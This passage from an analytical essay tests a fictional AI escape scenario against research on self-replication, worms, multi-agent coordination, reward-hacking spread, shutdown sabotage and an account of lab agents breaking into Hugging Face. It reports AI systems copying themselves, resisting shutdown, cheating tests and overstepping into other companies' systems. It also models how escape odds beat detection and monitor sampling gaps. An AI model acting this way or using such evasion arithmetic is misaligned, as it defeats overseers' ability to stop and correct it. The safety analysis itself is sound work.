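Sable could not use just any 2,000 chips, though. GPU servers commonly hold eight chips, so a single copy would need at least 13 servers with very fast connections between them. Such groups of servers exist mostly in professionally run data centers, and a small number of AI and cloud companies own the largest. A small model, by contrast, can run on any single server with a suitable chip.

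Renting is the simpler way to get machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the cloud price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, 2,000 A100s would cost $48,000 to $96,000 a day, or roughly $18 million to $35 million a year. A copy running on 134 chips would cost at most $268 an hour. If it did 100 jobs at a time, each job would have to earn only $2.68 an hour to cover the rent, so an AI that can find paid work could probably pay for its own hardware.

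To rent chips, an AI would also need accounts, a way to pay and an identity that passes the providers' checks. A new customer who wants hundreds of connected chips usually has to deal with a salesperson. An AI could rent smaller groups from several providers under different names, but each account would give someone another chance to notice it.

Copies could avoid paying for GPUs by stealing time on other people's, but the owners have paid a great deal for them and may notice when their own work slows down. Agents have already used computing power without permission on a small scale. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba said an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Mining is much easier than running a large model on scattered machines, because each mining machine can work alone.

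### Copying on request

The early experiments tested only whether a model could set itself up on a machine it already had access to, not whether it could find one. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai connected 32 language models to the same simple agent software and told each one to copy itself (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They ran ten trials per model and counted a trial as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered messages.

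Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. One with only 14 billion parameters, or weights, succeeded in one trial out of ten, while one with 123 billion succeeded in seven. Pan and colleagues used mainly models with public weights. A "copy" of a closed model would still have depended on its developer's server, so the developer could have stopped it by switching the server off.

Both the original and the copy ran in simulated machines on one physical server, and the agents did not have to find or pay for anything. The experiment tested whether a model could move its files, install the missing software and start a new service. Replication requires these steps, but they are also ordinary work for a systems administrator. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on other tasks related to replication and reported that the models could do few of the key ones.

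RepliBench, published a month later, covers more of the process. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided replication into four areas: getting resources, taking model weights out, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's early-2025 model, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, according to Air and colleagues. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

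Scores have risen a lot since the first models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were good at getting money and computing power, but weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

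The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Scores on separate tasks are also a poor guide to whether an AI could complete a whole attempt, because it would have to finish the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60 percent chance of success at each of ten steps would have almost no chance of completing them all, unless it could retry the ones that failed.

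### Copying that nobody asked for

Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to (*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, 2025). The researchers gave 21 models and variants the job of running an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. Each had ten trials in two situations.

In the first scenario, a service received too many requests, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Adding instances of the service was a sensible way to do that, so the test was whether the agent would add more than it needed. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did so in every trial, adding 66 instances in all. Claude Sonnet 4 added 20, an average of two per trial, and never added more than it needed.

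In the second situation, an automatic process kept removing instances to free up resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. The best solution was to start a separate service that the process would leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4 now created too many instances in nine of ten trials. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, gives the results for all 21 models. Seven started a separate service in at least one trial. Many of the others kept adding instances to the original service while the process kept removing them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash created 90 instances in ten trials and started a separate service in only two.

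Zhang and colleagues say that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. In the second situation, 11 of the 21 created too many instances at least once. But the agents were managing the cluster with its normal controls, as their job required, and the closed models' weights never left their developers. Zhang and colleagues also counted starting a separate service as both completing the task and a kind of escape, so an agent could not do the job well without seeming to escape. These results are better evidence that the agents used resources carelessly than that they wanted to spread.

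Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini had added instances in nine of ten trials without the ban. With the ban, it added them in two, and in three when it was also warned that failure would lead to shutdown. Zhang and colleagues interpret this increase as a tendency to ignore limits when survival is at stake, but the difference is a single trial. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly, but their own table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still adding instances in every trial.

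### Breaking in first

In the Fudan and Shanghai experiments, the agents already had access to the machines they used. In Palisade Research's experiment of May 2026, the agent had to gain access itself. Air and colleagues gave it one instruction, to break into a server and install a complete working AI there, including the weights, the software that runs them and the agent's tools. They gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered messages.

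The tests covered four open-weight Qwen models, which copied themselves, and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. The number after each Qwen name in the table is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Release | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
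|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
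| Qwen3.6-27B | | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable for measuring ability, but refusals also prevent copies. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 15 percent and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 to 7 percent. Refusals are weak protection in open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train them away.

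Anthropic's models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. By Opus 4.6, the models had little trouble installing the copy, which was one of the stages where the AI Security Institute had found models weakest only a few months earlier.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They set up rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second and installed itself there. That copy did the same to the third, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. One successful chain shows that copies can reproduce, but not how often they would. In a larger series on simulated machines,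 Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of second steps and 6 percent of third steps, and again it never refused.

Low rates don't rule out growth. A population of copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it:

R = n × p > 1

Here n is the number of targets a copy tries, and p is its chance of success with each. If p is 33 percent, a copy has to try just over three targets, and if p is 6 percent, it has to try about 16. One replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could try 16 targets in a day if it could find that many with suitable hardware.

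In their experiment, Air and colleagues told each agent which machine to attack, so the agents did not have to find one. Every target had a GPU able to run the model and one simple, deliberately planted weakness, with none of the defenses that a real company would add. Only a small fraction of publicly reachable servers have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines that are also poorly protected is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures its skill on easy targets and does not mean that it could spread across the internet.

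A month later, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, showed one way to reduce the need for GPUs. They built a worm that used an open-weight model from 2025 to decide how to attack each machine. Only some of the machines it took over needed a GPU, because the others sent their prompts to those machines.

In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines (62 percent) in a closed test network and produced up to seven generations of copies. The researchers had given every machine at least one weakness, as Palisade did, and had designated only five as GPU machines. They did not have enough chips to equip these five in every run, so the model ran on a shared pool of their own GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured GPU in about 69 percent of 32 attempts. The main experiment therefore shows how far such a worm might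 spread once it has enough computing power, and it may overstate how fast it would spread.

People built and released this worm, so it is also evidence about what criminals could do. But an escaped AI could use the same design, in which a few powerful machines run the model for many weaker ones.

### Household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman write that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across even cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. The copies would have no central machine that anyone could switch off. They might spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If they doubled every three days, one copy would become about a million in 60 days, unless suitable devices ran out first.

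The study tested parts of this process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. This ability matters because household devices vary far more than servers do, and ordinary malware cannot adapt to a device its author never planned for.

A second test split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes and ran it at 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, the model would produce about 34,000 tokens, or 25,000 words, a day. A person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours would think nearly eight times as many. A job that requires an agent to use 100,000 tokens would take the boxes three days.

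Sable could not run usefully on such boxes. At the same number of weights per box as in the test, its four trillion weights would need about 2,300 boxes. If each box also took as long to process its share as in the test, Sable would produce one token every six or seven minutes.

The third test ran the whole copying cycle in a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The devices did not require a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on success in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests left out some security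 steps.

Critics focused on these simplifications. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that their design ensured success. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site *The Register* made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

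Kurtzer is right that the model directing the copying in the third test never ran on the devices, so it did not reproduce itself, and that it had no login to get past. But Zhou and Freeman acknowledge these limits, and their claim is about what small models will soon be able to do. The nine types of hardware are better evidence for that claim than the eight imitation devices.

Zhou and Freeman's forecast is more open to question. They write that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps, but make mistakes when they do them all in order. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate, and small models that spread by copying their weights might follow soon after. The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate.

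The forecast could still come true, since the year isn't over. That would require a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer to complete the same cycle about as reliably as GLM-5.2. Palisade's results make that plausible. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to count, broke into servers and copied itself onto them in May, although those servers had large GPUs. Of the two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, the older never produced a working copy and the newer did so in 13 percent of runs. Even if the forecast comes true, it covers only devices without logins. Real devices often have weak security, but a model would still have to find them and break in.

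### Agents that copy only text

An agent can also spread without moving any weights. Liu and colleagues describe OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on the user's computer and works with many models. A text file named SOUL holds the agent's main instructions, and other files hold its memories and skills. The agent can send requests over the internet to a model that runs elsewhere.

Some AI agents consist of text files and access to a model that runs on other computers. Fifty kilobytes of text, or about 8,000 words, is enough for detailed instructions and a good set of notes. Sable's weights are 160 million times as large. A program can make another such agent by copying the files to any cheap computer and giving the new agent access to a model. The copy needs no GPU of its own, but somebody has to pay for its use of the model.

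Text can carry some behavior from one model to another. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote their own SOUL files. The researchers then gave three other models the file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten and tested them with 30 hidden or misleading instructions. Qwen3-32B fell for 16 of these before the change and ten after it. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from seven to four, and a larger Qwen model from 11 to ten. The samples are small, but the file seems to have made the other models a little more cautious.

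Still, instructions are a small part of what makes an AI capable. If Sable wrote such a file and another company's model followed it, Sable would have a helper with that model's abilities and habits, much like a distilled model.

Agents that rent a model also depend on whoever runs it. Pan and colleagues left most closed models out of their experiment for this reason. An agent that rents Claude has not escaped, because Anthropic can close its account. An agent that rents an open-weight model is harder to stop, because many companies offer the same weights and the agent can switch providers if one cuts it off. Its weak point is money, since it has to keep paying a provider.

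### From small models to large ones

Open-weight models don't have to escape their developers, who gave up the power to switch them off when they published the weights. Such a model can copy itself by downloading the file. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. An open-weight model that tried to spread could therefore skip stealing its own weights, one of the hardest steps in Sable's story. But the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear is far more capable than any of these models, and probably much larger.

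Better small models would narrow the gap, and they are improving quickly. The AI Security Institute found that on computer security tasks GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If surviving unnoticed on other people's machines takes a fixed level of ability, open-weight models will reach it a few months after closed ones do. If it depends on how an AI compares with its defenders, the lag helps the defenders, because they can use the stronger models. Models with the same ability that are small enough for a home computer are likely to arrive later still.

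A large model might instead produce smaller successors by teaching them. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for a language model to reproduce, including training a child model on its own output. Small language models could replicate and even evolve, and leading models could write programs that did so. Teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. An escaped AI that wanted a full copy of itself would therefore have to move its weights and find enough GPUs to run them.

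But Sable may not need many full copies of itself. One full copy on 134 rented chips could direct thousands of small models and text agents, much as the GPU machines in the Toronto worm handled the reasoning for the other machines. The small models and agents would be easy to replace, but the full copy would be expensive and difficult to move, and it would need a data center whose owner did not know what was running there.

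No experiment has tested that arrangement with a leading model. A good controlled test would give the model a copy of its weights and a little money. It would use real cloud companies, with their usual identity checks and with security staff who had not been told about the test. The model would have to rent enough hardware, earn the rent and keep itself running for several months. If it succeeded, the size of its weights would no longer be a strong reason to think Sable's story impossible.

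## Whether copies would act together, and whether parallel attempts help

In the book, a full copy of Sable directs thousands of helpers, which works only because they keep to its plan. In experiments on real models, copies of the same model have sabotaged each other under some conditions and picked up each other's bad habits under others. Even if copies cooperate perfectly, what they achieve by working in parallel can grow much more slowly than their number.

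### What copies share

Instances of a model share the same knowledge and built-in tendencies. Given the same text, they choose the next word from the same probabilities. But each instance has its own text, which includes its instructions, the messages it has received and a record of its actions. They often have different jobs too, because different people started them.

Whether shared weights make copies allies depends on what their goals are about. If training leaves a model with the goal that people or machines prove as many theorems as possible, it doesn't matter which copy does the proving. All the copies rank outcomes in the same order, and one would accept being switched off if that let another prove more. If training instead leaves the model with the goal of finishing whatever job someone gives it, "my job" means something different in each copy, and two copies that need the same machine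 are rivals. A goal of staying switched on also divides the copies, because each one's goal is to keep itself running.

Bostrom argues that a program with many copies has little reason to protect any one of them. This holds only if the program's goals are about the world, as Sable's are. Today's agents get most of their goals from a prompt, so experiments on them mainly show how copies behave when each has its own job.

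### Copies that sabotaged each other

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 13, 2026) describes a test in which three instances of the same model worked on a shared machine. Each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each of several Claude models, with each run lasting up to four hours.

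The copies soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own software. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a victory by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in June, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many runs that ended peacefully, the copies apologized, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in.

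Only one of the three could carry out its orders, so the test doesn't show that copies with compatible jobs would fight. An accident at Anthropic comes closer to showing that. Some Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematical problems when a fault made them share a folder and a usage limit for a service. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Their orders didn't conflict, but they were competing for resources. Anthropic had observed this only once.

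Older models offer some support for the hope that escaped copies would defeat each other, but Mythos 5 offers little. In several runs, its copies settled their conflict by agreeing to a contest over which programming language made the program perform best, and the losers then gave up the task their users had set. A group of escaped copies would need to make peace in roughly the same way, through an agreement of their own that overrode their orders.

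### Copies that followed each other

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

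The effect was smaller in some other models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents posted no warnings, 11 percent of agents cheated in the next round and 30 percent cheated three rounds later.

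The agents in these experiments had no common plan. They copied a method that worked and that the system seemed to allow. But if one copy posted its escape method where others could read it, imitation alone might lead many of them to try it. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others.

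Other results from the same experiments suggest that copies don't automatically take each other's side. When Vaid made an instance of gpt-5.6-luna the reviewer of its teammates' code, it approved only one of 172 cheats. The reviewer had the same weights as the agents that wrote the cheats, so the difference came from their roles. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When agents could see one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82 percent of agents still cheating after one warning.

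The habit also depended mostly on what the agents had recently read. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't. When a fresh instance took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. Restarting every instance without its old records would therefore remove most of the effect, unless the developer had already trained the model on those records. Vaid leaves open whether such training would make the habit permanent.

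Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports on a study that tested whether models protect other models, and on outside experts' doubts about it. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said he would expect protective behavior from systems trained on human writing, because people are protective by default. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute preferred to say that models are "just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better. Models that only imitate loyalty could still interfere with a shutdown. But they might stop helping another copy when doing so meant giving something up, whereas copies with a shared goal would have a reason to keep helping.

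Groups of AI agents can also behave worse than their members. In simulated consulting firms and software teams, Anthropic found that several agents working together reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### Agreeing without a message

Copies on separate networks have to find each other before they can cooperate. Shared weights help, because copies in the same situation often make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a project to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, so two agents picked at random would have matched at least 35 percent of the time. In economics, a focal point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Copies could use one as a meeting place by posting messages wherever seemed most obvious to them.

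Agents can also coordinate by watching each other's actions. In a pricing game, agents told only to maximize their own profit could not communicate directly, but they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

But agents that make the same choice can still fail to cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if they all do it. The agents could talk, yet they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time. In another test, agents with no way to coordinate had to share a system that could handle few jobs. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

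Predictable copies are also easier to catch. The developer has the weights too, so it can start an instance, describe the situation and see which meeting place the instance picks. The developer could then watch that place or post false messages there. False messages would probably fool weaker models more than stronger ones. In one test, an agent had four informants, one of whom sometimes lied. Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85 percent of the time however often that informant lied, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

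Even copies that are willing to cooperate can do worse when they divide up a problem. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make and split the facts among them so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong answer. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups also did badly on software projects with many connected parts. In groups of 80, the older models proposed nearly 900 changes or more to the code but completed few of them. Most newer models avoided conflicts by having each agent keep to its own files.

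Sable's plan is fairly well suited to copies with these weaknesses, because earning money, befriending lonely people and sabotaging rivals are largely separate jobs, and one coordinator holds the facts. The plan would be less convincing if it needed hundreds of copies to build one complicated thing together.

### What ten routes are worth

If an AI tries n routes, each works with probability p, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

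P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If copies of an AI try ten escape routes, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The worry that only one route has to work relies on this calculation. If all ten routes depend on the same unpatched flaw in one firewall, they all work or all fail, and the chance stays at 20 percent.

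Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the flaw exists, and that if it does, each route works half the time. Each route taken alone still has a 20 percent chance. Together the ten have

0.4 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.40

and no number of further routes could raise the total above 40 percent.

Copies of one model are likely to think of similar approaches. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Giving copies different assignments, or letting them specialize, makes their work more varied. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using about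 a quarter as much computing. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections, and within them the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so organizing the same model differently led it to find different flaws.

Tests in which outsiders attack a model provide better evidence on repeated attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that attackers' success rate on one benchmark rose from 0.1 percent with one attempt to 4.8 percent with a hundred.

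In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and repetition helped much less than the formula for independent attempts would suggest. Against Mythos 5 without added safeguards, 0.45 percent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, independently of the others, the attacker would have broken about 24 scenarios, but it broke only eight. Against the older Opus 4.8, 7 percent of attempts succeeded, which should have been enough to break all 40 scenarios, but the attacker failed to break 17. Some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. After a hundred failures against the same barrier, the next attempt has a worse chance than the average suggests, because the barrier is probably one of the strong ones.

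The same arithmetic can work for defenders. If an AI has to get through three independent barriers and has a 20 percent chance at each, its chance of passing all three is 0.8 percent. With ten independent routes, each behind its own three barriers, its chance of getting through at least one route is 7.7 percent. But if one flaw opens all three barriers on a route, the chance for that route rises to 20 percent. Defenders should therefore make their barriers as different as possible, and make all the AI's routes run through at least one common barrier. A hardware limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights are unlikely to share a flaw, whereas three monitoring programs written by the same model might well share one.

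### When one alarm stops every copy

None of this counts the cost of getting caught. Suppose that in each round an attempt succeeds with probability s, or people detect it and end the whole effort with probability d. Otherwise nothing changes and the AI tries again. Its chance of eventual success, P, is its chance of winning now plus its chance of reaching another round in the same position:

P = s + (1 − s − d) × P

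which gives

P = s / (s + d)

If s is 0.05 and d is 0.10, the AI's chance of success is one third, however long it is willing to keep trying, and the contest lasts fewer than seven rounds on average. Making quieter attempts would help the AI more than making more of them. For example, if s is 0.01 and d is 0.002, it would succeed 83 percent of the time, but the contest would last about 83 rounds on average.

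How much ten copies add depends on what an alarm does. The table uses the same s and d for each copy as in the first example and assumes that the copies' luck is independent.

| What an alarm does | One copy | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only the copy that set it off | 33% | 98% |
| Stops every copy, but too late to prevent an escape in the same round | 33% | 50% |
| Stops every copy in time to prevent an escape in the same round | 33% | 19% |

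The gap between the last two rows grows quickly with the number of copies. With 100 copies, the AI's chance of escape is over 99 percent if the alarm comes too late and less than 1 in 30,000 if it comes in time. Whether parallel attempts help therefore depends on whether people can halt everything faster than an escape can finish. This is another reason to limit outgoing data, since a slower transfer gives people more time to respond to an alarm.

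Clumsy copies make things worse for the AI. Suppose one copy has a good plan, with a 30 percent chance of success in each round and a 5 percent chance of detection. Alone, it would escape 86 percent of the time. Now add nine copies with poor plans, each with a 1 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of detection. If any alarm stops them all, and no two copies succeed or get caught at exactly the same moment, the chances add up to

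0.39 / (0.39 + 0.95) ≈ 0.29

A careful copy would do best to restrain the others, but it can do that only if it can contact them and they obey it. Galvanic's customers run many instances of Sable in different circumstances. Until those instances are in contact, the plan depends on every one of them waiting without being told to.

The formula also shows why people have to act on what they detect. If a company treats each attempt as an isolated bug, fixes it and carries on, the AI can keep trying. In the formula, d is then close to zero, and the AI will almost certainly succeed eventually. Anthropic's August risk report relies partly on detection. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, a model would have to think about a harmful act so much that the company would catch it at least once. He doubts that this warning would look different from the misbehavior the company already detects and tolerates.

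According to the same commentary, one of Anthropic's monitors checks a quarter of the steps where the company's most common coding agents might do something with a large effect. If an escape attempt took ten such steps and the monitor sampled them at random, it would check at least one 94 percent of the time, but only after the step had been taken. A second filter then cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, though in two cases it also discards most true alarms. Staff review about 50 records a week. The system helps show what models do, but it would often be too slow to stop an escape in progress.

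If every unfiltered warning halted every copy, the company's work would stop constantly, and staff would soon look for ways around the alarm. The company could instead reserve the automatic halt for a few actions that agents almost never have a good reason to take, such as trying to copy the weights to an unapproved machine. False alarms would then be rare enough to tolerate.

Such a halt works only while one organization can switch off all the copies. Galvanic can do that until the weights get out, so during the theft one careless instance could ruin the plan for the rest. Once copies run on machines with different owners in several places, catching one no longer stops the others, and each new group of machines improves Sable's odds. Working in parallel therefore helps Sable much more after its escape than during it.

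## Whether an AI would try to leave

An AI that could copy out its weights and find machines to run them on would still need a reason to leave. Sable leaves because Galvanic keeps it from getting what it wants. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents left the closed environments their developers had put them in and broke into other organizations' computers because they were trying to pass a test.

### Three reasons to leave

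An AI might leave because it values its own survival, whatever else it cares about. It might also leave to prevent people from switching it off or retraining it before it achieves some other long-term goal. Or it might leave its sandbox to get something it needs for its current task, such as a file on the internet.

The first steps can look identical in all three cases. What the AI does later says more about its reason.

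| Reason for leaving | When the current task is done | If ending its own run would help |
|---|---|---|
| To survive | Keeps itself running | Refuses |
| To pursue a long-lasting goal | Keeps itself running until it reaches the goal | Accepts, if another copy will carry on |
| To finish a task | Has no reason to go on | Accepts |

Sable and Omohundro's chess robot are both in the middle row. A long-lasting goal differs from an ordinary task mainly in how long it takes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone shuts an agent down. If its task takes three days, the chance of a shutdown before it finishes is about 3 percent, which is hardly worth the effort of preventing. If the task takes a year, the chance is about 97 percent, and an agent that cares only about finishing would have nearly as much reason to avoid shutdown as one that cares about survival.

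### Staged tests

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024) reports the best-known early test. Apollo Research gave models a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and told them to pursue it at all costs. The models then found documents saying that the company would replace them, and a file that appeared to contain their own weights. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy the file to another server in about 2 percent of runs. Critics objected that the phrase "at all costs" invited the copying. Without that instruction, Apollo still found scheming, but only rarely.

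Shutdown tests met a similar objection. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model simply had two conflicting orders. When they reran the test and told o3 that the shutdown took priority over the problems, it stopped interfering.

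Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. Some, including xAI's Grok 4, still sabotaged the shutdown. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. They may have resisted because survival mattered to them, or because they had learned the behavior from science fiction in their training data. Every model also still had problems left to solve, so the tests can't clearly distinguish a drive to survive from a drive to finish the task.

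### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and turned off several other safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access and were each supposed to work alone, but they could all install software from the same internal library.

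Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest, about 5 percent, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

This timeline draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's longer technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

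| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note in the software library asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon start leaving notes too. |
| May 26 | Agents gain access to the internet. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity and some of the notes. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. They advise that the evaluation doesn't need to stop. |
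| July 4–6 | Heavy use by the agents crashes the library. OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it and rebuilds it, which erases the messages. |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system attacked it. It doesn't know whose. |
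| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity. The same day, agents gain administrator access to one of its research clusters. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

The agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

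Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company locked the agents out on July 13. OpenAI's alert came six days later. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It now says it should have responded earlier to the signs it saw from late May onward. It also says that the monitors already reading the reasoning of many of its other agents would have caught this activity more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned them on for these evaluations.

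### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the agents' messages and reasoning over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack.

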